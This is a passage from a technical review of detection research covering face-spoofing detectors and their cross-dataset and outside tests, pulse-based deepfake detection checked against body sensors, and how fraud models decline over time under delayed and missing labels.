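| Replay-Attack | 9.81% | 5.45% |
| OULU-NPU | 7.35% | 10.88% |
| Mean | 7.63% | 7.40% |

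These errors are far below 19.8%, the best average error after training on one dataset. Some methods have even lower errors. Feng and colleagues list one that combines an image encoder with a language model and has a mean error of 1.33%.

Training on more datasets seems to help. When Feng and colleagues trained on two, MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack, the error was 8.29% on CASIA-FASD and 12.11% on OULU-NPU. Adding a third dataset lowered these errors to 4.49% and 7.35%.

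The two lines of work also set their thresholds differently. Feng and colleagues chose the threshold on the test set itself, which leaves out errors like those in the dark room. An operator installing a detector at a new site cannot do this, because they have no labelled attacks from that site. A method called FLIP had a mean error of 3.01% in the comparison by Feng and colleagues, but three versions of it that Lorenz and colleagues trained on single datasets had transfer errors of 22.9% to 28.1%. The amount of training data and the choice of threshold probably both contribute to this gap, but the published figures do not separate their effects.

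The left-out dataset also influenced the detector's design, even though the detector never trained on it. Feng and colleagues chose their pretrained model because it had the best average score on these same four tests. Other teams have tuned their methods against the same four datasets for years.

Cao and Ma offer some evidence that their method changes what a detector learns. Over the first 8,000 training steps, an earlier detector responded mainly to the same few frequency bands, while theirs responded to almost the whole spectrum. They call the earlier detector's bands shortcuts, but a few bands can also contain real evidence of a replay, such as the moiré pattern that appears when a camera films a screen. The method can't distinguish shortcuts from such evidence, so it may suppress both. Its lower error suggests that responding to more of the spectrum helps on balance, at least for these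 attacks.

The attacks in all four datasets are prints and replays. If they all share some accidental feature, such as a slight loss of sharpness from filming a picture of a picture, a detector could rely on it and pass every transfer test. The feature would stop revealing attacks once attackers had sharper screens. Cao and Ma warn that their method may not work on attacks very different from those in the training data.

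### Training on simple attacks and testing on harder ones

In a 2025 competition, teams trained face-spoofing detectors on relatively simple attacks, and the test used more advanced ones. *UniAttackData+* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's dataset, which has 18,250 genuine videos and 679,097 fake ones from 2,875 people. The fakes cover 14 types of physical attack, including prints, replays and masks, and 40 types of digital manipulation.

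The twelve finalists' ACERs ranged from 0.144% to 32.81%. All the teams had the same official training data, so the differences came from their models, their training methods and any material they added. One team, from the same laboratory as Feng and colleagues, used DINOv2 with Registers, kept most of its weights fixed, and finished seventh, at 11.07%.

The top teams' low errors are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. The second-placed team, with an error of 0.178%, created its own synthetic attacks for training, including computer-rendered resin masks. Resin masks are one of the dataset's attack types, so the team may have anticipated part of the test. This is a sensible way to build a detector, but the resulting error gives little indication of how well it would detect attacks that nobody has anticipated.

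The third-placed team reached 0.53% with a different method. It took 13 faces that it knew to be genuine, found the 100 test items with the closest embeddings, and labelled them genuine. This requires a whole batch of test recordings at once, whereas a login system has to decide about each person on arrival. The method's success also implies that the test set contained only about 100 genuine items, so one wrongly rejected face would add about half a percentage point to ACER, more than the difference between second and third place.

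Lin and colleagues report that detectors that combine ordinary video with depth and infrared images often lose more accuracy in new conditions than detectors that use video alone. In one of their examples, a model learns that attacks show reflections in the video and infrared images together with a flat surface in the depth image. A mask isn't flat, so it doesn't match that combination, even though each sensor may still provide useful information.

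### Tests by outside bodies

Researchers who build a detector usually choose its test data too. In an outside test, another organisation makes the attacks and runs the detectors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published such an evaluation in 2023 (Ngan, Grother and Hom, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). It covered passive detectors, which analyse an ordinary picture or video, rather than active ones, which also ask the user to do something, such as turn their head.

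NIST tested 82 spoof-detection algorithms against nine types of attack. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* concludes that the best of them catch most spoofs, at least in the laboratory. According to ID Tech Wire, NIST did not fully disclose the attack types, so developers could not prepare for all of them. This makes the test harder to game than a public dataset.

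Biometric Update reports that the algorithm from the company ID R&D let through almost no attacks that used printed photographs or replays. Flexible silicone masks were harder to detect. Only three algorithms in the mask test rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users, which Biometric Update describes as the limit for practical use. The two results measure different errors, but they suggest, as the public datasets do, that a detector can be excellent against prints and replays and still be impractical against masks.

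Prints and masks don't correspond exactly to known and unknown attacks, because companies train on private data and some may have had plenty of masks. When an algorithm does worse on one type, an outside tester can't tell from the results alone whether that type was missing from the training data or looks more like a real face.

NIST also found that combining several algorithms improved performance. If they had all relied on the same cue, they would have made the same mistakes, and combining them would have helped little. At least some of them probably use different cues, as retrained copies of one model can.

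The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran a more recent test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, with 6 active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that performance varied widely and that spoofing detection did far worse than matching a selfie to an identity document. A system that matches faces very well may therefore be much worse at telling whether the person is present.

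An active system by Identy.io had the best result, an attack error of zero (Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*). A system that stops all 300 attacks in a test could still have a true error rate as high as about 1% on attacks of that kind, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result gives no upper limit on the error rate for other kinds of attack.

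DHS also divided the attacks into classes A, B and C. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* says that the company Aware's active system blocked every attack in classes A and B, and its passive system blocked every attack in class C. Aware did not claim a perfect record across all three classes for either system. The ISO standard's example describes the same situation, where an average over attack types hides the one type that gets through.

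Active and passive results are hard to compare because, according to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the passive systems scored samples that DHS had recorded earlier, while the active test covered the whole process with real users. Companies also choose which results to advertise. Paravision (2026) says its passive system was the only one of its kind to meet all of DHS's thresholds and beat the best active system on security. Identy.io says its active system was the only one of the 18 to let no attacks through. Both claims can be true only if the companies measure security differently or disagree about which active system was best.

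DHS published the results under code names, so a company can reveal a good result and stay silent about a bad one. The press releases alone would therefore give a much more favourable impression than the full results. If Paravision's statement is accurate, the other eleven passive systems each missed at least one threshold.

LivDet, a long-running series of competitions, runs similar tests for fingerprints and irises. Schuckers tracks its progress by averaging the two error rates for the top two entrants across all the databases in each competition. This average shows what the best developers could achieve, but it is a weaker guide to how a typical product performs.

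### Spoofing of real identity checks

Official reports show that attacks also happen outside test sites. In a November 2024 alert, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) said that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, particularly forged identity documents meant to get past identity checks. Some criminals had opened accounts with identities apparently created with generative AI, and had used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. These reports come from cases that a bank noticed, often through something other than the face check, such as how money later moved through the account. They cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many attempts went unnoticed, but they include attacks that no laboratory chose in advance.

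## Comparing a signal with an independent measurement of the pulse

Transfer tests can show that a face-spoofing detector fails on new recordings, but they can't show which cue caused the failure. A pulse is easier to examine because its link to living skin has a physical explanation and a sensor on the body can measure it separately from the video.

With each heartbeat, the amount of blood in the skin of the face rises and falls. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so the skin changes colour very slightly. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) recovers the pulse from these changes using an ordinary camera. Software finds the face and averages its red, green and blue values in every frame, then combines the three colours to keep the pulse and cancel other changes. One common method, CHROM, divides each colour by its own average over time and computes:

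X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

pulse signal = X − αY

Here α is the standard deviation of X divided by that of Y. If a passing cloud dims all three colours by 1%, X and Y both fall by 1%, so the subtraction removes most of the change. Blood affects the three colours unequally, so the pulse remains. The software then looks for the strongest rhythm between about 0.7 and 3 cycles per second (Hz), or 42 to 180 beats per minute.

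### The pulse as a sign of genuine video

Researchers first used the pulse to detect face spoofing, since printed photographs and masks do not show the periodic colour change of living skin. *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Facial Recognition with RGB Cameras* (Ming, Visani and colleagues, 2020) points out that a video replay of high enough quality does show this change. The replay contains the pulse of the person recorded, so a pulse detector accepts it.

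The idea seemed better suited to deepfakes, videos in which a deep-learning model has replaced or generated a face, because the software that makes them does not model blood flow. *FakeCatcher* (Ciftci, Demir and Yin, 2019) compared the pulse to a mark on banknotes that counterfeiters cannot reproduce. The researchers divided the face into 32 areas, extracted a pulse signal from each and trained a small network on the results. It classified 96% of videos correctly on one public dataset and 91.07% on a collection of 142 videos from online sources. On that collection, the network classified 87.62% of short video segments correctly from pulse signals, while a simple network given single face images classified 54.56% correctly. The researchers attributed this difference to the biological signal.

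Some of Ciftci and colleagues' other results did not fit this explanation well. When they compared pairs of real and fake videos, they identified the real one 94.92% of the time using frequencies above 4.68 Hz (more than 280 beats per minute), but only 88.51% of the time using the band from 1.05 to 3.04 Hz, which contains most heart rates. They also chose not to run their method on whole frames because the background contains no biological signal, although that test could have shown whether the method needed a biological signal.

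Boccignone, Bursic and colleagues, in *DeepFakes Have no Heart*, reached an average accuracy of 93.40% with features that they interpreted as signs of disrupted heart activity. They had no sensor readings from the people in the videos, so they could not check that interpretation. *Detecting Deepfake Videos Using Euler Video Magnification* (2021) had reported visible pulsation in a deepfake.

### Deepfakes with an inherited pulse

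For *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues (2025) filmed twelve people talking and reading in a studio. For some participants, they also recorded an electrocardiogram, which measures the heart's electrical activity, and the pulse from a sensor on the skin. They then used the recordings to make 858 face swaps, which keep the original person's head movements and expressions but show someone else's face. They made 32 more with DeepFaceLive, an open-source tool that swaps faces in real time.

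To measure heart rate, they aligned the face across frames and analysed ten seconds at a time. They measured the rhythms in two patches of background and subtracted them, so that they would not mistake flicker from the camera or video compression for a pulse.

| Video | Average heart-rate error against the body sensor | Median correlation with the source video's heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1.80 beats per minute | not applicable |
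| Their own face swaps | 1.85 beats per minute | 0.55 |
| DeepFaceLive face swaps | 3.24 beats per minute | 0.89 |

For the face swaps, the sensor readings came from the person in the source video. The errors are small even for people at rest. If resting heart rates were spread evenly between 60 and 90, always guessing 75 would give an average error of 7.5 beats per minute. The correlations are less consistent, partly because a seated person's heart rate changes so little that small errors can hide its rises and falls. *Deepfakes Now Have a Heartbeat* (2025), the announcement from the researchers' institute, Fraunhofer HHI, says the patterns "matched exactly", which overstates a median correlation of 0.55.

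The inherited pulse was also weaker than the original. In one genuine recording, the pulse was twice as strong as a background rhythm at about 150 beats per minute. In a deepfake made from it, the two were about equally strong. Results on older public deepfakes varied widely, with correlations from −0.23 to 0.91 in one set.

The rPPG signal in these deepfakes reflected a real pulse, but it was the pulse of the person in the source video. If a fraudster puts a customer's face over live video of himself during an identity check, a pulse detector could correctly find a heart rate of 70 beats per minute and accept the video, even though the pulse is the fraudster's.

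The physical explanation was sound, but it only connects the signal to living skin somewhere in the making of the video. The signal is a valid sign of authenticity only if that skin belongs to the person shown. Like any other effect of a target property, a pulse is weak evidence of the property if something else can produce it. Here the forger needed practically no effort to produce a pulse, because the source footage already contained one.

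### What pulse-based detectors respond to

If deepfakes can have a pulse, the high accuracy of the early detectors needs another explanation. In *PulseGuard*, Harraq and Aldwairi (2026) studied talking-face deepfakes, which animate a single photograph to match an audio track and so have no source video to inherit a pulse from. A detector that relied on the pulse should do better on these than on face swaps. But DeepFakesON-Phys, a pulse-based detector with a reported AUC of 0.999 on face swaps, reached only 0.576 on talking-face deepfakes.

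In a second paper, *Pulse or Provenance?* (2026), the same two researchers trained their own classifiers on colour changes in real and talking-face videos.

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Face | 0.998 |
| Background | 0.998 |
| Whole frame | 0.999 |
| Face, heart-rate frequencies only (0.7–4 Hz) | 0.943 |
| Face, higher frequencies only (4–12 Hz) | 0.992 |
| Face, with the frames in random order | 0.521 |
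| Output of a network built to extract the pulse | 0.869 |

Signals from the background, which has no blood flow, worked as well as signals from the face. The network designed to measure a pulse did worse than the simple colour signal. Adding an artificial pulse to the fakes raised the share that the classifier accepted only from 2.0% to 2.5%, whereas changing the fast flicker between frames could reverse most of its decisions.

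Some of that flicker seems to come from the way these deepfakes are made. The researchers recreated real videos by animating their first frame, and a classifier distinguished the copies from the originals with an AUC of up to 0.931. When they rebuilt every frame from itself, the AUC was 0.582. The flicker may be a real trace of synthesis, although it has nothing to do with the heart. But the classifiers had also learned to recognise where a video came from. One trained on talking-face deepfakes labelled 99.1% of real videos from another dataset as fake, which would make it useless on footage from an unfamiliar source.

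These classifiers resemble published pulse detectors but are not identical to them, so other detectors may use different cues. Harraq and Aldwairi showed that their classifiers did not rely mainly on a pulse, but they could not show that every fake lacked one because the videos came without sensor readings.

### Local blood flow and the 2026 studies

Seibold and colleagues suggest looking at how the pulse varies across the face. The signal differs in strength and timing from one area to another because blood follows the anatomy of the vessels. A face swap might preserve the average pulse but disturb this pattern. The researchers trained an image classifier on maps of local blood flow from some of their videos and got an AUC of 87.4% in a preliminary test. This is promising, but such a classifier could also learn traces of the face swap that have nothing to do with blood, so it would need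 the same kinds of checks as the earlier detectors.

Jędrasiak and Bijoch (2026), in *Physiological and morphometric biomarkers for synthetic media detection*, tested individual physiological measures on 2,730 genuine clips and 43,641 synthetic or manipulated ones. For each measure, they used the genuine clips to set a limit beyond which a value counted as abnormal. Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats, was abnormal in 36% of the fakes and 14% of the genuine clips, with an AUC of 0.73. A measure of how closely the pulse was synchronized across different areas of the face was abnormal in 35% of the fakes and 15% of the genuine clips, with an AUC of 0.71. The largest ratio between fake and genuine clips, 4.7, came from a measure of face shape.

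This is consistent with the finding that deepfakes can have a realistic heart rate, because a deepfake can reproduce the average rate and still get the variation between beats wrong. For example, beats spaced 0.8 seconds apart and beats spaced alternately 0.7 and 0.9 seconds apart both average 75 beats per minute, but only the second rhythm varies from beat to beat. Noise in a weak pulse signal could also make the beats look irregular.

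The two studies also examined different kinds of fakes. Seibold and colleagues used only face swaps for their sensor comparison, while face swaps made up 35% of the manipulated material in the later study. The rest included faces animated with another person's movements and scenes generated from scratch, which may preserve less of a real pulse or none. Even so, 64% of the fakes had normal heart-rate variability.

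Jędrasiak and Bijoch had no electrocardiogram or other sensor readings, so they go too far in stating that the results confirm an absence of natural blood pulsation. Differences in noise or compression could have contributed to the abnormal values. Jędrasiak and Bijoch recommend the measures as supporting evidence, not as a detector. If 100 of 10,000 videos were fake, the heart-rate variability test would flag 36 fakes and 1,386 genuine videos.

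*Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir, 2026) helps connect the two sets of results because it compares two kinds of deepfake using recordings with sensor data. The researchers made 594 face swaps and 594 motion transfers, which animate a person's face with movements from another video, from 198 videos of 81 people. They compared the heart rate in each deepfake with the sensor reading from the original recording.

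| Video | Average heart-rate error | AUC of one waveform measure against real video |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.13 beats per minute | not applicable |
| Face swap | 5.70 beats per minute | 0.655 |
| Motion transfer | 12.51 beats per minute | 0.934 |

How much of the pulse survives in a deepfake therefore depends heavily on how the deepfake is made. The face swaps lost more of the pulse than those of Seibold and colleagues, possibly because the original videos had much lower resolution or the swapping software was different.

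The large error for motion transfer does not prove that the pulse disappeared. The sensor readings came from the person whose face appears in the video, so the error would also have been large if some of the pulse of the person supplying the movements had carried over. No comparable readings existed for that second person.

The AUC of 0.934 would also be hard to achieve in practice, because the waveform measure compares the video with the sensor reading, which someone checking an unknown video doesn't have. Yang and colleagues also trained a detector that doesn't need a sensor reading. It had an AUC of 0.8927 on face swaps using pulse features alone, but it could again be responding to traces of the editing.

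### What a sensor reading adds

Researchers can use labels to measure whether a signal separates fake videos from real ones, but not to determine whether the signal is a pulse or whose pulse it is. With a sensor reading of the person's pulse, they can first check the camera measurement on genuine video. If the software cannot recover a known pulse there, its failure to find one in a deepfake is weak evidence that the pulse is absent.

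In *On Using rPPG Signals for DeepFake Detection*, D'Amelio, Lanzarotti and colleagues (2023) took eight recordings with readings from a pulse oximeter, which measures the pulse by shining light through the body, and swapped every person's face with every other's. In uncompressed video, the pulse was significantly clearer in the originals than in the fakes, although the fakes kept some of it. After heavy compression, it was weak in both, with no significant difference. A team with only compressed videos could have found no clear pulse in the fakes and blamed the face swap, even though compression had almost removed the pulse from the originals too.

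In uncompressed video, a detector did better with the heart-rate frequencies removed than with only those frequencies, but in compressed video the reverse was generally true. Because the detector could work with either set of frequencies, accuracy alone was not enough to tell whether it was using heart-related information.

Few deepfake datasets include sensor readings of the pulse, because the people who built the main ones were not studying it. D'Amelio and colleagues note that such datasets typically start from YouTube videos, and nobody can now measure the heart rate of the people in them. New recordings require volunteers, sensors synchronised with the camera, and video in which compression has not erased the faint colour changes caused by the pulse. The studies that used sensors were therefore small, covering eight, twelve and 81 people. The data are also hard to share because they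 combine medical measurements with identifiable faces. Yang and colleagues are withholding their deepfakes for data-protection reasons.

A wholly invented person has no pulse to measure. Researchers can still attach sensors to anyone whose footage goes into the video and find out whether a pulse detected in the video came from them. If it matches none of them, researchers cannot tell from the sensor readings alone whether the software generated it or the measurement picked up noise.

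## Records of fraud models after deployment

A payment company learns whether a payment was fraudulent only afterwards, from a cardholder's dispute or an investigator's phone call. The company compares the model's scores with these later labels, month by month, to check whether the model still works. This record can show that a signal is weakening, but it usually can't show which of several explanations is correct.

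### Testing a model on later payments

In a time-ordered test, researchers train a model on payments up to a set date, freeze it and test it separately on each later period. They also have to freeze every other choice that depends on data. For example, in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) used only the training period to select the input fields and the values that fill gaps in them. Using the whole dataset would have given the model information from the future.

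A random split puts payments from every month into both the training and the test data. The model has therefore been trained on examples of each new kind of fraud before the test, so it can score well and still fail on next month's payments.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in their meaning

With X as the details of a payment and Y as its label (1 for fraud), virtual drift changes P(X) but leaves P(Y | X) alone, while real drift changes P(Y | X). Real drift sounds like a change of tactics, but it doesn't require one. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, describe a fraud system tested on two of Microsoft's business partners. They point out that the joint probability also splits into P(X | Y) × P(Y), so it can change because people behave differently or because fraud becomes more or less common. Bayes' rule connects this to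 the risk of a payment:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(X | Y = 1) × P(Y = 1) / P(X)

Suppose a pattern appears in 40% of frauds and 2% of honest payments. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a payment with the pattern has a 3.9% chance of being fraud. If fraud doubles to 0.4% and the 40% and 2% rates stay the same, the chance rises to 7.4%. This is real drift, but the AUC doesn't change because the pattern still separates fraud from honest payments equally well.

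Virtual drift can do the opposite and lower the AUC while every risk stays constant. In another invented example, a model's only input is whether the customer has used the merchant before, and customers try many more new merchants during a holiday.

| | Ordinary month | Holiday month |
|---|---|---|
| Payments at unfamiliar merchants | 5,000 of 10,000 | 9,000 of 10,000 |
| Fraud rate at unfamiliar merchants | 2% | 2% |
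| Fraud rate at familiar merchants | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The model still estimates risk correctly in the holiday month. Its AUC falls because most honest payments look like risky ones, and it would recover once customers went back to their usual shops.

### Late labels and missing labels

Fraud investigators have time to check only a few alerts, and labels for nearly all other payments arrive later. Much of the early research assumed instead that the true label of every payment was available by the next day. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) designed the method in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* around the limited checks and late labels. The same group described the whole process in a longer paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, based on the system of a company they worked with.

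In that system, the terminal first checks details such as the PIN and the balance. Simple rules then block requests that look clearly fraudulent. The company authorises the rest and enters them in a database, where a model ranks them by risk. Investigators phone the cardholders behind the riskiest payments and record what they learn. The remaining payments have no label until a cardholder disputes them. After a set time without a dispute, such as a month, the company counts them as genuine, so a fraud that the customer never notices enters the next training set labelled as genuine.

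*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a working system, from the first fraud on a card to the blocking of the card. The company had blocked only 1% of the defrauded cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days, but chargebacks can take much longer.

A delay alone makes the record late but doesn't bias it. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that the record becomes biased when the model's decisions, or the labels themselves, affect which labels arrive. Fraud systems usually have this problem. Suppose a month contains 100 frauds. The model raises alerts for 60, and investigators confirm them all within a day. Cardholders report only 10 of the other 40 in the first week. The record then shows that the model caught 60 of 70 frauds,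 or 86%. Once the remaining 30 are reported, the figure falls to 60%. A team that compares last week's early figure with last year's final one would wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

Blocked payments are a worse problem because they never produce a chargeback and, in this system, never reach an investigator. Mao and colleagues therefore treat automatic rejections as doubtful evidence of fraud. A customer whose payment the system wrongly rejected can complain, but if they shop elsewhere instead, the labels don't record the mistake.

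Missing labels can even make a model appear to decay. Suppose a model ranks 70 of 100 frauds near the top in tests, and the company then uses it to block payments. The frauds that still go through and get labeled are mostly the 30 that the model ranks low. Its AUC on labeled payments is now much worse, although neither the model nor the fraudsters have changed. The company can avoid this by scoring payments without acting on the scores, as Han and colleagues did, but it then has to let through some fraud that it could have stopped.

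Some measures also depend on how many frauds occur. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measure precision as the share of cards checked by investigators that turn out to be compromised. If investigators check 100 cards and 40 are compromised, precision is 40%. But if only 50 compromised cards existed that day, no model could have scored above 50%, and this one achieved 80% of the possible maximum. Precision can therefore fall in a month with little fraud even if the model is no worse at detecting it. Correcting for this requires the total number of compromised cards, which the company learns only after the delay.

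### Five months on a Chinese payment platform

*Online Fraud Detection via Test-Time Retrieval-Based Representation Enrichment* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard a decline can be to interpret. They trained two models on data up to September 2022 from a mobile payment platform in China, froze them and tested them on each of the next five months.

The models' only input was a list of up to 300 buttons that the user had pressed in the app during the previous 24 hours. They did not receive the amount of a payment or its recipient. Each button had a code for its position in the app. A pattern in such a list is a nearly pure example of an opaque feature, since few people could look at 300 button codes and explain why they suggest fraud.

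Both models got worse over the five months. The AUC of one of them, a Transformer, fell from 0.831 in October to 0.799 in February. Both did especially badly in January 2023, the month of the Chinese New Year holiday, and partly recovered in February.

Qiao and colleagues attribute the overall decline to fraudsters' evolving tactics. They blame the holiday for the January dip, because fraudsters then want extra money for festive expenses and potential victims spend more and are less careful. They say the February rebound confirms this explanation.

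The rebound shows that at least part of the January decline was temporary. The models were frozen and could not have learned to recognise a new tactic by February, so the AUC should have stayed low if fraudsters had found a lasting way around them. But a temporary decline fits other explanations equally well. Customers sending gifts and buying train tickets presumably press different buttons from usual, which could have lowered the AUC, as in the merchant example, without any change in how fraudsters behave. Qiao and colleagues mention increased spending, so they accept that the holiday affects customers too.

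The slower decline is also ambiguous. Some types of crime are easier to detect from button presses than others. On the same platform, the same kind of model reached an AUC of 0.818 for money laundering but only 0.648 for account takeovers. If one month's fraud included more of a type that is hard to detect, the AUC would fall even if no fraudster had changed tactics. An app update could also have moved some buttons and changed their identifiers. The share of fraud rose from 7.90% in the training month to 9.92% in February, but this can't explain the decline because a change in that share alone doesn't affect AUC.

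In another experiment in the paper, the researchers added a component to the model that finds recent payments similar to the one being scored and mixes their average representation into that payment's own. The component uses no fraud labels for the recent payments. It raised the Transformer's AUC from 0.831 to 0.832 in October and from 0.799 to 0.823 in February. When the researchers drew the similar payments from the training month instead, the February AUC was only 0.803.

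The addition therefore removed most of the decline without any information about which new payments were fraudulent. This suggests that much of the decline came from changes in typical behaviour that are visible in unlabelled data. Changes in fraudsters' behaviour could also have contributed, since they would appear in the same data. The result may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers took the similar payments from the test data itself. When scoring a payment from early February, the model could apparently use information from payments made weeks later, which a working system could not do.

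Five months of data from a single winter are also too few to tell a seasonal pattern from a lasting one. Qiao and colleagues call the January dip recurring drift, but they observed it only once. Data from a second January would help, as would data on whether honest customers' behaviour had changed as much as the fraudsters'. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues list changes in both groups' behaviour as causes of drift in card payments, and give holiday shopping as an example of a change in customers' behaviour.

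### The same payments with different models

A decline caused by fraudsters' tactics should affect more than one model. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) trained several models on the earliest 442,905 payments in a dataset and tested them on the latest 147,635. The AUC of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, fell by 0.0017 to 0.9004. The AUC of an LSTM, a neural network that reads events in order, fell by 0.0626 to 0.8579. These losses imply starting AUCs of about 0.902 for XGBoost and 0.921 for the LSTM, so the LSTM looked better until the researchers tested it on later payments.

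The paper says that the LSTM declined because fraud tactics evolve. But if changing tactics had caused the whole loss, XGBoost would probably have declined too. The LSTM may have declined because it relied on a pattern in the order of payments that was less stable than the fraud itself.

Ozechi tested a Random Forest and an Isolation Forest on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of 590,540 card payments. The previous study probably used the same data, since it had exactly as many payments. Ozechi trained the models on the first 60% of the payments and split the rest into four consecutive test periods. The Random Forest, which learns from fraud labels, showed no significant drop in AUC in any period. The Isolation Forest uses no labels and flags payments that differ from the rest. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 between the first and last test periods, and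 the area under its precision-recall curve fell by 46%.

Ozechi concludes that the inputs had shifted while their relation to fraud had stayed the same. The first claim is well supported, since between 54% and 70% of the input fields had changed significantly in each period. The second rests partly on a weak test. Ozechi trained a classifier to tell old payments from new ones and found that it did not improve when it was also given the fraud labels. But about 96% of the payments were genuine, so even a large change confined to the frauds could hardly have affected the classifier's accuracy. The Random Forest's steady performance is better evidence that the relation was stable.

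Another of the study's results casts doubt on Ozechi's claim that the shift in inputs also caused the Isolation Forest's decline. Ozechi trained four more Isolation Forests, one on each of the later periods, and tested them on every period. All four did worse on the last period than on the first. The one trained on the third period, for example, had an F1 of 0.30 on the first and 0.22 on the last. If the original model had declined because its training data were out of date, models trained on newer data should have done better on the newest payments. More likely, the frauds in the last period were harder for all the models to recognise as unusual. Fraud was also somewhat rarer then (3.75% of payments instead of 4.32%), which lowers both measures a little.

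When there is only one training date, it is hard to tell whether a model does worse because it is older or because the test period is more difficult. *Drift Happens* (2026), which did not study fraud, separates these effects by training models on data up to many different dates. It then averages all results with the same gap between training and test, so a difficult year counts against newer models as well as older ones. Qiao and colleagues had a single training date, so they could not do this for January.

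### Systems that expect fraudsters to respond

Fraudsters change targets over time. Mao and colleagues tracked ten products at one business and compared the odds of fraud for each with the average. On March 1 fraudsters were targeting product B, but by April 15 its risk had fallen below average and they had moved to product G. The researchers gave their model the recent fraud rate for each product, email domain and country, computed over four weeks and over eight. A four-week rate above the eight-week rate suggests an attack in progress. The model's weights stay fixed, but these inputs change as fraud moves.

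With false alarms held at 0.5% of honest payments, the model with the extra inputs caught 2.23% more fraud at one business and 12.3% more at the other than the same model without them. However, Mao and colleagues split the payments randomly for this comparison, so the test payments came from the same months as the training payments, and the gains don't show how long the approach would keep working. Late chargebacks also make the most recent fraud rates look too low, which weakens the warning at the start of an attack.

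Amazon's FraudFox goes further and assumes that fraudsters learn from its decisions. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that combines the scores of several risk models and decides whether to pass an order or send it to an investigator. It passes an order if the estimated probability of fraud is below

s_max = 1 − (v·d − c) / (v·(m + d) + f)

Here v is the price, m the profit margin, d the share of the price lost if a fraud gets through, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. With the invented values m = 10%, d = 90%, c = $5 and f = $20, the system would pass a $50 order if its fraud probability was at most 43%, but a $500 order only if it was at most 14%.

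Butler and colleagues expect fraudsters to probe the system until they find orders that fall just below this limit. When a new fraud label arrives, FraudFox therefore gives it a weight that depends on the order's distance D from the limit:

weight = β·e^(−αD)

The next update gives the most weight to orders near the limit and very little to orders far from it. A separate setting makes the influence of older orders fade faster. The constants α and β have no natural values, so Amazon tries many combinations and picks one that suits its current budget for investigations.

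Amazon uses FraudFox, and a chart in the paper shows lower fraud losses with it than without it. The chart gives no amounts, so the size of the benefit is unclear. In a synthetic test, the researchers gave the system a nearly perfect risk model and a nearly useless one, then swapped their quality halfway through. Losses jumped, then fell as FraudFox shifted its weights, and they fell faster with forgetting turned on. This shows that the system can adapt to a sudden change, but the change was not a response to anything FraudFox had done.

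The paper illustrates the crowding below the limit with a drawing but gives no data. A company could easily see this pattern even if nobody was probing its system, because it stops many of the frauds above the limit and so loses money mostly to those below. Better evidence would be fraud that moved when Amazon moved the limit. Researchers have measured this kind of response directly in a field experiment in Kenya.

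### How well standard attacks fit card fraud

Adapting to a fraud model can be harder than research on adversarial examples suggests. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, explain why attacks designed for image classifiers don't transfer well to fraud detection. An attacker can usually change any pixel in an image and try as often as they like, but a card thief has a limited number of stolen cards and loses some while experimenting. The model also compares each payment with the card's history, which the thief may not know, and uses facts that no customer can see, such as how much fraud a terminal has had recently.

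The thief's feedback is also unreliable. A payment may go through and the card may still be blocked a day later after an investigator's review, so the thief can't be sure which behaviour the model accepted. The company may also have retrained the model in the meantime.

In a doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) tested some of the most common attacks from the academic literature and found that they worked poorly in card fraud because they were designed for a different kind of attacker. Lunghi also showed that an attack can be designed specifically for card fraud, so the poor results of the common attacks do not guarantee safety. Real fraudsters also don't need academic algorithms, since they can learn through trial and error and move on to another shop when one becomes difficult.

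Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that every decline in a fraud model's performance comes from an attack. If deliberate evasion is difficult and expensive, ordinary changes in customers and in the mix of fraud become more plausible explanations. Lunghi and colleagues warn that a company that overestimates the threat may accept a less accurate model in exchange for robustness, and then face more false alarms and miss more ordinary fraud every day.

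### Longer gaps in Android malware

Published fraud records rarely cover more than a few months. Malware research has longer records because old apps remain available for study. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) used Android apps dated from 2008 to 2020, including about 70,000 malicious ones. Some were run on real phones and others on emulators, which imitate a phone in software. The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier on apps from one year and tested them on apps from other years.

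They used two sets of features. Static features list what an app declares, such as the permissions it requests. Dynamic features count the requests it makes to the operating system while running. Accuracy on unaltered apps fell as the gap between training and test data grew, most sharply for models trained on data from 2008 to 2011.

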